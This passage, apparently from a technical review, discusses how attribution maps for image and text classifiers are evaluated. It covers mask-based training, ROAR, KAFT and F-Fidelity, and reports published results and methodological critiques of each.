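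These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline, because two ordinary training runs also differ when only the random seed changes. Suppose, hypothetically, that the maps of an ordinary network and a mask-trained network correlate at 0.4. If the maps of two ordinary networks also correlate at 0.4, the comparison gives no evidence that masking changed the maps.

The random seed can have a large effect on explanations. On a dataset of German credit applicants, Black and colleagues found that models of similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) reports that maps from two independently trained copies of InceptionV3, an image network, differed considerably for every attribution method tested. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) separately varied the seed,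 the order of the training data and dropout (randomly switching off units), and found no real link between a network's size and the consistency of its explanations. Carter and colleagues provide related but less direct evidence for photographs, having found that one ResNet18 did badly on pixels chosen with another.

The baseline depends on how finely one compares attribution maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) notes that maps can vary between seeds, but its own correlations, which use scores for whole image regions, stayed stable when the networks were retrained from new seeds. In Black and colleagues' experiments, combining several models into an ensemble also roughly doubled the agreement of attributions on key metrics. Comparing ten ordinary networks with ten mask-trained ones would therefore detect smaller effects,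 but it would describe the typical network rather than any particular one.

### Hiding the dog's face

The idea that masking changes what a network uses predates its use in testing attributions. In *Hide-and-Seek*, Singh and Lee (2017) wanted a network trained only on class labels to locate objects in photographs. Such networks tended to mark only an object's most distinctive part, such as a dog's face, because that was enough to identify the class. To counter this, Singh and Lee divided each training image into a grid and hid each patch with a probability of 0.5, choosing new patches each time the image was used. They filled the hidden patches with the dataset's mean colour and tested the network on whole images.

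To locate an object, they used a class activation map, which multiplies the last layer's features at each position by their weights for the class. They drew a box around the largest bright area and counted the box as correct if it overlapped the true one by more than 50%. The table gives ImageNet results in percent, with hidden patches of 32 by 32 pixels.

| Network | Training images | Correct boxes, given the class | Correct classes |
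|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Whole | 54.90 | 60.23 |
| AlexNet | Patches hidden | 58.75 | 57.94 |
| GoogLeNet | Whole | 58.41 | 71.95 |
| GoogLeNet | Patches hidden | 60.29 | 70.70 |

The boxes improved while classification got worse. Singh and Lee also averaged the maps of five separately trained ordinary AlexNets, which raised the share of correct boxes to 56.91%, still below that of a single network trained with hidden patches. This makes it less likely that the improvement came from a lucky seed, though it isn't a true seed baseline because it doesn't give the spread between single runs.

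The hidden patches had to be solid. When Singh and Lee instead dropped half of the individual pixel values in both training and testing, only 53.48% of the boxes were correct. They explain that dropping scattered pixels leaves some of the dog's face visible, so the network can keep using it.

These maps are fairly direct evidence about the network, because in this design the class score is the average of the map. But each position in the last layer receives information from a wide area of the photograph, so a bright spot over the tail may partly reflect information from the face. Singh and Lee did not test whether removing the tail now mattered more.

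Later work also cast doubt on the improvement. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) object that researchers had chosen their methods' settings using the true locations of objects, which the task is supposed to rule out. Under a common protocol, the five most recent methods did not greatly improve on plain class activation maps. In the scores reprinted in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), averaged over three architectures, Hide-and-Seek scored 62.6 on ImageNet against 62.4 for the plain method, 60.6 against 61.1 on birds, and 57.4 against 60.0 on OpenImages, another photo collection.

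One possible reason is the brightness threshold that turns a map into a box. If hiding patches mainly makes the dimmer parts of a map brighter, a better threshold for the ordinary network could have much the same effect. But the re-evaluation doesn't show that the networks use the same features, because two networks can draw equally good boxes from different parts of an animal.

### Blacked-out patches and dropped patches

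Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied tolerance of masks more directly by removing 16-by-16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and comparing a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer of similar size. A vision transformer converts each patch into a token that records its position, then processes the tokens as a set, so the researchers could drop the tokens of the missing patches. The ResNet needs a complete grid of pixels, so they blacked out the patches in its images.

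The ResNet's predictions drifted towards a few classes that resemble the mask, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions that changed were largely unrelated to the original ones. Its predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant patches were removed first, which suggests that the black squares caused the changes rather than the lost content. The transformer's predictions stayed the same for much longer, and those that changed usually moved to a related class. The transformer did better than the ResNet even with blacked-out patches, so part of its advantage comes from the architecture.

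Jain and colleagues then retrained a ResNet and a transformer with half of the image patches removed at random. The retrained ResNet's predictions stayed the same through the removal of far more patches than the ordinary ResNet's did. The retrained transformer behaved much like the ordinary one, so Jain and colleagues conclude that researchers can test an ordinary transformer without retraining it.

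That conclusion about tolerance is sound. But the comparison counts how many predictions survive, and two networks can lose the same number on different images or because of different patches. Similar curves therefore don't establish that the two transformers use the same features. For the ResNet, the gap between the curves could come from familiarity with black squares, wider use of the photograph, or both.

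Another of their experiments tests more directly which features the models use. They computed explanations with LIME, which switches patches on and off at random and fits a linear model to the results. They then removed the top-ranked patches from a network's input images, using four rankings: one from the network's own explanation, one from a twin trained from another seed, one from the other architecture, and a random order. On the ordinary ResNet, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, its own ranking had the largest effect and its twin's the second largest. After the ResNet was trained with missing patches, its own ranking also had the largest effect.

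The black squares overwhelmed any differences there were, so the ordinary ResNet's result is not evidence that its features are random. After retraining, the network's own explanation predicted its behaviour better than its twin's explanation did, so mask training had not made networks from different seeds interchangeable. An ideal network trained on random masks, however, would depend only on the data.

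### Masks that follow the network's own gradients

Hiding random patches penalises a network that depends on any one part of an image. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, used masks that push the other way. At each training step, they computed the gradient for every pixel and replaced the half with the lowest values by random colours. They then minimised

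loss = L(f(X), Y) + λ·D(f(X) ‖ f(X̃))

Here L is the usual classification loss, X̃ is the masked image, and λ, which is set to 1, weights the second term. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the network gives the same class probabilities with and without the masked pixels. The second term therefore penalizes the network for depending on pixels outside its own top-ranked half.

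Accuracy hardly changed, going from 99.4% to 99.3% on MNIST, from 92.0% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.6% to 96.9% on photographs of birds, averaged over five runs. The gradient maps became sparser and concentrated on the object. The training is meant to produce such maps, so they are weak evidence that the model bases its decisions on something new, particularly as gradients can change without any predicted label changing.

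A deletion test on MNIST is more informative. Ismail and colleagues replaced the top-ranked pixels with black, the normal background of these images, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. When plain gradients ranked the pixels, the area was about 3,360 for the ordinary network and 1,818 for the one with guided training. The maps may have become better at finding the pixels that matter, or the network may have come to depend on fewer pixels or to tolerate deletions less well. Testing both networks with the same pixels deleted would help separate a change in the network from a change in the maps.

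The text results fit the idea that the choice of masks matters. Comprehensiveness measures how much a model's confidence falls when the words selected by an explanation are removed. On film reviews, guided training raised the comprehensiveness of gradient explanations from 0.200 to 0.240, whereas the random masks of Hase and colleagues lowered comprehensiveness on other datasets. The models and explanation methods also differed, so this is only weak evidence that guided masks concentrate a model's reliance on fewer words and random masks spread it over more.

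### Attribution rankings before and after

Random masks can also change which attribution methods score best. In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2023) masked half of the training batches with a mix of single pixels and small squares. Accuracy on intact images fell from 93.0% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10, from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet, and from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101.

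They then masked each network's input pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first, and recorded the network's score for the predicted class. With a good attribution, the score falls quickly in the first order and slowly in the second, so they graded methods by the area between the two curves. A random ranking gives an area of 0. The table gives the results on Food101.

| Attribution method | Ordinary network | Mask-trained network |
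|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Gradient times input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| SmoothGrad times input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 31.2 | 31.3 |

SmoothGrad-Squared performs best on the ordinary network, but all three signed methods far outperform it on the mask-trained one. The reason appears in the second masking order, which starts with the pixels that count most against the class. Masking them initially raises the mask-trained network's score for the class, as it should, but immediately lowers the ordinary network's score. Brocki and Chung suspect that the disturbance from the masks hides the benefit of removing evidence against the class.

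Brocki and Chung infer that the rapid sign changes in these maps, which many researchers regard as noise, may reflect how networks decide. The results support this for the mask-trained network. Extending the inference to the ordinary network requires assuming that both use the same evidence, and the study computed separate maps for the two. They share the usual objection to ROAR, that it scores a new network, but their own results also come from the mask-trained network rather than the ordinary one.

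The experiment shows that tolerance can be specific to the mask. Brocki and Chung also trained networks with random erasing, a common technique that blanks out one rectangle per image. These networks matched the ordinary network's 83.5% accuracy on Food101, but their scores fell rapidly under pixel masks, much as the ordinary network's did. If erasing rectangles had taught them to use much more of the image, they might have tolerated other masks at least somewhat better.

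Jain and colleagues' comparison of explanations suggests a way to test whether the features changed too. One could rank pixels by the ordinary network's map and mask them in that order in the mask-trained network's input. If that map did as well as one from a second mask-trained network with a different seed, mask training would have changed the ranking no more than a new seed does. Such direct comparisons are rare. None of the four studies of mask training described so far measures how much an ordinary and a mask-trained network differ in predictions, attributions or representations on intact images and compares that with the difference between two ordinary runs.

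Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, trained ImageNet networks further, starting from their existing weights, for 30 epochs (passes through the data) with one random patch missing from half of the images. A ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images rose slightly, from 76.12% to 76.92%. On images missing the patches whose removal did the most harm, it rose from 41.94% to 53.97%. Deleting those patches therefore lowered accuracy by about 23 points after the extra training, compared with 34 before. The network's reliance on them under this mask changed, but this may be because it had become familiar with the blank patch or because it made better use of the other patches.

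Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the extra training could alter a network's behaviour, but report almost no negative effect on accuracy or on the learned features. They conclude that the retrained networks suit other tasks about as well as the originals. But features can be equally useful without being the same. Another 30 epochs of training would also change a network somewhat even without masks, so the proper control is a copy of the original trained for the same 30 epochs on intact photographs.

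## Fine-tuning the explained model briefly instead of retraining it

Retraining from random weights discards everything f learned. A compromise is to start from f's weights and train on masked inputs, ideally stopping once the network can handle them and before it learns to use other features. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues fine-tune f on images masked according to the attribution being tested, and their strictest version changes only the last layer. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune all of f on random masks, then limit how much of the input the test removes.

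### What negative scores leave behind

Cai and colleagues asked why popular attribution methods do worse than a random ranking in ROAR. A good ROAR score requires masking to remove almost all information about the label, and an attribution cannot guarantee this because it describes only what f uses. Cai and colleagues call the information that remains "residual information". Some of it comes from features that f never learned to use or that only repeat others. They also trace some of it to the sign of the scores, a source Lundberg and colleagues had already noticed in two-class problems.

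A feature gets a negative score when it counts against the class being explained. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so when 90% are gone, only the lowest-scoring tenth remain. These pixels are often strong evidence for some other class.

Suppose a dataset has 100 photos of each of ten animals. Stripes are visible in all the zebra photos, in 60 of the tiger photos and nowhere else. The network treats stripes mainly as evidence for zebras, so they score positively in a zebra photo and negatively in a tiger photo. ROAR then hides the stripes on the zebras and leaves them on the tigers.

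| | Photos with visible stripes | Share of these that show tigers | Information about "tiger or not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before masking | 160 | 37.5% | 0.08 bits |
| After masking | 60 | 100% | 0.23 bits |

A network retrained on the masked photos can learn that stripes always mean a tiger. For the general case, let γ be the share of images in class y, p the share that contain the feature, and α the share of those that belong to y. Here γ = 0.1, p = 0.16 and α = 0.375. Masking changes the probability of y as follows:

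feature visible: α → 1

feature not visible: (γ − αp)/(1 − p) → (γ − αp)/(1 − αp)

Cai and colleagues offer a proof that masking always raises the mutual information between the feature and y. The proof requires the feature to be more common in y than in the other classes combined, but an approximation hides this condition. Tiger stripes meet it, since they are visible in 60% of tiger photos and 11% of the others. But if there are three equally common classes, and the feature appears in a tenth of y, all of the second class and none of the third, masking lowers the mutual information from 0.13 to 0.05 bits.

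When the condition holds, the problem is a form of mask leakage, because the class determines which parts of the input stay visible, as with the word "bad" in Madsen and colleagues' film review example.

A correct attribution can even give negative scores to the object itself. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a network gives 60% to tiger, 30% to zebra and 10% to horse without stripes, and adding stripes raises the raw score for tiger by 1 and for zebra by 2. The probability of tiger then falls to 41%, although its raw score went up.

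Cai and colleagues also use the sign to reinterpret the original ROAR results. Methods that square the scores or take a variance lose the sign, so ROAR tested them under easier conditions than the signed methods. This can only partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well, because Hooker and colleagues found that squaring a single map without averaging helped only a little.

### Keeping the top features

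The simplest remedy is to remove features by absolute score, so that strong evidence is removed first whichever class it supports. Redundant features that f ignores still remain. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the top-ranked features and mask the rest, so that a good attribution gives high accuracy instead of low. The attribution then needs to include only enough of the useful information, not every copy of it. Hooker and colleagues had tried this order with full retraining and found that it barely distinguished between the attribution methods.

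To use less computation and stay closer to f, Cai and colleagues replace retraining with fine-tuning. Keep-and-fine-tune (KAFT) starts from f's weights and trains all the layers for 30 epochs on masked copies of 20% of the training images. A stricter version, KAFT-C, trains only the last layer, called the classification head, which turns internal features into class scores. KAFT-C uses 10% of the images for 10 epochs. A companion test also trains only the head but removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores.

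They trained a small network on MNIST, a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and an EfficientNet on STL10, another collection of small photographs. They repeated each test five times. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 90% of the pixels masked. The original network scores 94.4% on intact images.

| Test | Better score | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
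| Remove top, retrain (ROAR) | Low | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| Keep top, retrain | High | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| Keep top, fine-tune all layers | High | 42.2 | 46.4 | 62.5 | 70.0 |
| Keep top, fine-tune head | High | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |
| Remove by absolute score, fine-tune head | Low | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 19.7 |

Every method does worse than random in ROAR, as in the original study, and also on the other two datasets. Integrated Gradients was the best of the three methods in ROAR on STL10 and the worst on MNIST. It came first on every dataset in all the tests that keep the top features, followed by SmoothGrad and then the plain gradient. Its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 after full retraining is smaller than the variation between runs, but it is much clearer after fine-tuning. In the last row, no method beats random masking.

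The first two rows also allow a comparison that Cai and colleagues recommend. ROAR at 90% leaves the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels, and if an attribution is good, the highest-ranked tenth should be more useful. Integrated Gradients passes this test on all three datasets, but SmoothGrad and the plain gradient pass it only on MNIST.

Mask leakage also raises accuracy when the top features are kept instead of removed, but then it makes the attribution look better rather than worse. A network fine-tuned on the attribution's own masks can learn to use this leakage. If only the head is fine-tuned, it can do so only if the frozen layers already respond to the mask's shape.

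Cai and colleagues say that training only the head takes a hundredth of the compute of full retraining. They calculated this figure, rather than measuring it, by multiplying a tenth of the images by a tenth of the epochs. Their own settings give a reduction by a factor of 300 on STL10, 80 on CIFAR-10 and only 30 on MNIST, where the original training took 30 epochs. The head must also be retrained for every attribution method and every share of masked pixels.

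### What the frozen layers preserve

Cai and colleagues argue that freezing the hidden layers means the evaluation still measures f's original behaviour, because training can no longer reorganise unused features. This is true of information that the hidden layers discard, but they can also pass on information that the original head does not use, and a new head can use it.

In the two-feature example, model A uses x1 and model B uses x2, the weaker predictor. The table gives the accuracy when a test keeps one feature and sets the other to 0.

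| Model | Features that reach the head | Feature kept | f unchanged | New head | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 and x2 | x1 (correct) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A | x1 and x2 | x2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A | x1 only | x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | x1 and x2 | x2 (correct) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | x1 and x2 | x1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The two versions of A give the same output for every input, yet the same attribution scores 0.8 for one and 0.5 for the other. The difference comes from information that A never uses in its decisions. For B, the wrong attribution scores higher than the correct one, as it does after full retraining.

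Freezing the old layers therefore preserves f's representation of the image but not its rule for turning that representation into a decision. The score estimates how much label information a new head can extract from those layers. The distinction matters most for networks adapted from a large general-purpose one, since their hidden layers probably contain many features that the current task doesn't use. Cai and colleagues single out such networks as cases where full retraining is impractical.

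Freezing layers also brings back the problem that retraining was meant to solve, because the frozen layers were not trained on masked images. The table gives a rough idea of how much of the problem returns, showing accuracy in percent with 90% of the pixels masked at random.

| Dataset | Head fine-tuned | All layers fine-tuned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32.9 | 56.0 | 78.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.1 | 42.2 | 63.3 |
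| STL10 | 15.3 | 33.9 | 60.2 |

The visible pixels contain enough information to reach the accuracy in the last column, but a network with a new head can use only a small part of that information. The fine-tuned networks also saw fewer images, which accounts for some of the gap. This handicap affects all the attribution methods, but not necessarily equally, since one contiguous masked region may disrupt the hidden layers less than thousands of scattered ones.

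### The expectation that Integrated Gradients should win

Cai and colleagues judge the tests partly by whether the tests rank the methods in the order expected from theory. They expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad because it compares each pixel with an explicit baseline, an image that represents missing information, and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient because it averages out noise. The tests that keep the top features produced this order, which Cai and colleagues count as support for those tests.

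The tests then ranked the methods in a different order on ImageNet. Cai and colleagues compared six methods on a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer, a vision transformer that processes an image in small windows. They trained only the models' heads. The table gives the area between the accuracy curve for keeping the top-ranked pixels and the curve for removing the pixels with the largest absolute scores. A larger area is better.

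| Attribution method | ResNet-50 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients (many baselines) | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Integrated Gradients with added noise | 30.07 | 30.05 |

On the Swin transformer, Integrated Gradients was hardly better than choosing pixels at random. Accuracy was 9.9% when the test kept the tenth of the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest, compared with 8.0% for a random tenth and 42.9% for the tenth ranked highest by the version with added noise.

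Cai and colleagues attribute this to Integrated Gradients rather than to the test, and suggest two causes. The output may hardly change along most of the path from the baseline to the image, so that uninformative gradients dominate the sum. The effects of different features may also cancel. For example, with f = (x1 − x2)², the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the two features are equal all along the path, so every gradient is zero and neither feature gets any credit. Yet setting either one to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise moves the points off the straight path, which would help prevent cancellation.

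Both explanations are plausible, and the cancellation example is correct. But they mean that Integrated Gradients was never guaranteed in theory to rank first. If its failure on one network reveals a fault in the method, its success on another is weak evidence that the test works. It is circular for the same researchers to validate the test by its ranking and then trust the test when it contradicts that ranking.

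The MNIST results suggest another reason for caution. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, the black background scores exactly zero, so every pixel with a nonzero score lies on the digit, whatever the network does. After the test removed 90% of the pixels by absolute score, accuracy was 11.35% in all five runs, which is exactly the share of 1s in the MNIST test set. The network therefore almost certainly received blank images and classified every one as a 1.

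A useful control would rank pixels only by their difference from the baseline, without using any network. If it scored nearly as well as Integrated Gradients, that method's score would mostly come from multiplying by the same difference. Another check would use attributions from a second network with the same accuracy, which should score lower than f's own if the test measures f. The best check would use a network known in advance to rely on particular features, such as those that Zhou and colleagues trained to read watermarks.

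### F-Fidelity

Zheng and colleagues fine-tune a copy of f on the true labels, randomly masking up to a share β of each input (10% by default). As with EVAL-X, the masks don't depend on the attribution, which prevents leakage and allows one copy to be used for every attribution method.

The test must then stay within what the copy has learned to handle. For an explanation made of the s highest-ranked features out of n, the test removes only a random part of them:

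share removed = min(0.5, βn/s)

It measures how far the copy's accuracy falls, averaged over 50 random draws. A second score measures the drop after removing a random part of the low-ranked features under the same cap, and a small drop is better.

The test removes at most a tenth of an image's pixels, which is 102 of the 1,024 in a CIFAR-100 image. If the explanation is the top 10% of pixels, the test removes 51 pixels, or half of the explanation. If the explanation is the top 50%, the test removes 102 pixels, or a fifth of the explanation.

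The cap limits how many pixels are missing, but not how close together they are. Fine-tuning removes pixels scattered across the whole image, whereas the test may remove half the pixels in one small patch, which rarely happens in the copy's training. The cap also makes redundancy harder to detect. Suppose f needs only one of two pixels, and both are in the top half of the ranking. The test removes each of them in 20% of the draws but both in only 4%, so neither looks important.

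### Explanations made worse on purpose

Zheng and colleagues checked their test against a known answer by adding increasing amounts of random noise to attribution maps, making six versions of each. The correct ranking runs from the least noisy version to the noisiest. Unlike the expectation about Integrated Gradients, this ranking assumes only that noise makes a reasonable map worse, and doesn't require knowing which attribution method is best.

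The table gives the rank correlation between each test's ranking and the correct ranking. Each test removes top-ranked pixels from the input of a small ResNet. The signs are set so that 1 means the correct order and −1 means the reverse. "Partial removal" is an earlier method by the same group that removes a random part of the explanation without fine-tuning.

| Map and dataset | f unchanged, full removal | ROAR | f unchanged, partial removal | F-Fidelity |
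|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity is never worse than the others. On CIFAR-100 with Grad-CAM, both ROAR and full removal tested on the unchanged model f rank the noisier maps higher. With f, this is probably because noise breaks Grad-CAM's solid patches into scattered pixels, and removing scattered pixels badly disrupts a network that hasn't been retrained. Zheng and colleagues attribute ROAR's result to mask leakage and possibly to poor training. F-Fidelity only partly corrects the order here, and its correlation on CIFAR-100 was just 0.26 with LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM.

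In three of the four rows, partial removal gives a perfect ranking with f unchanged. Most of the improvement on these photographs therefore comes from removing less, and fine-tuning helps only in the hardest case. Fine-tuning helped more with a network that detects boiler faults from sensor readings. In tests that removed the low-ranked readings, the correlation rose from 0.53 with partial removal to 0.86 with F-Fidelity.

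All four tests achieved a correlation of 1.00 in every row when they removed the low-ranked pixels of photographs and kept the top ones. This result supports Cai and colleagues' choice to keep the top features, and it does not depend on the assumption that any method should win.

However, the noise experiment cannot show whether the score is about f. If someone added noise to maps from a different network, those maps would also become less useful, and a test that measured only which pixels are informative about the label would still rank them correctly. A stricter experiment would mix f's map with increasing amounts of another network's map instead of noise. The score should then decline if the test measures how well a map explains f, but it might not decline at all if the test measures only informativeness about the label.

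### How much of f survives

On intact CIFAR-100 images, the fine-tuned copy of the ResNet is 73.1% accurate and the original is 73.2% accurate. With 10% of the pixels masked, the original falls to 41.8%, while the copy stays at 73.0%. Fine-tuning changed other networks' accuracy on intact inputs more. A vision transformer fell from 50.3% to 46.9%, while a convolutional network for the boiler data rose from 82.2% to 86.4%, so it must have answered some intact cases differently after fine-tuning.

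Zheng and colleagues also measured how often the copy and the original give the same prediction. Copies trained with a larger β tolerated masks better but agreed less with the original, so the researchers chose a β of 10% as a compromise. They report high agreement on intact images. To check whether the explanations had changed, they compared the two networks' Grad-CAM maps by eye on a few images and found that the maps highlighted similar regions. They didn't compare the differences between the copy and the original with those between two ordinary training runs.

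The fine-tuning also ran for 100 epochs and took 2,925 seconds on Tiny ImageNet, about as long as one retraining for ROAR. It saves time because it is done only once. Comparing two attribution methods took 4,026 seconds in total, against 7,378 for ROAR, and the gap grows with each additional method.

A proof by Zheng and colleagues gives a more basic reason to doubt that the copy stands in for f. It shows that their score can reveal how many features matter. If a digit covers a fifth of an image and the attribution ranks its pixels first, the drop in accuracy grows until the explanation covers the digit, then shrinks as background pixels dilute it. The proof assumes that the fine-tuned copy predicts the label from the visible features as well as the true probabilities allow. Like an ideal EVAL-X, such a copy would be the same for A and B, so the score depends less on f as fine-tuning gets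 closer to this ideal.

The two approaches differ in which part of f they expose to this risk.

| | KAFT | KAFT-C | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that change | All | Head only | All |
| Masks used in fine-tuning | The attribution's | The attribution's | Random |
| Largest share masked | 90% | 90% | 10% by default |
| Training target | True labels | True labels | True labels |
| Fine-tuning runs | One per method and masking level | One per method and masking level | One in total |

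KAFT-C keeps the hidden layers unchanged but replaces the decision rule with one that must work from a tenth of the image. F-Fidelity can change any layer, but the network has much less to learn because 90% of every image stays visible. F-Fidelity's copy probably behaves more like f, although KAFT-C's internal features stay closer to those of f. Either method could preserve more of f by training on f's outputs, as a surrogate does, instead of the labels.

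Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) adapt the inputs instead of the network. In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, they refill the masked regions with a diffusion model. This leaves f unchanged, but the score then depends on what the diffusion model generates.

Sometimes fine-tuning is unnecessary. Zheng and colleagues recommend first masking a small random share of the input and checking whether f's accuracy falls. An LSTM that classifies film reviews lost fewer than three points of accuracy when they masked 10% of the words, and its fine-tuned copy did no better on the masked reviews. The simple deletion test ranked the noisy explanations almost perfectly on this LSTM, so they advise using that test on models whose accuracy barely falls. The check covers only light masking, and Hase and colleagues found much larger losses in text classifiers when they removed 20% to 80% of the words.
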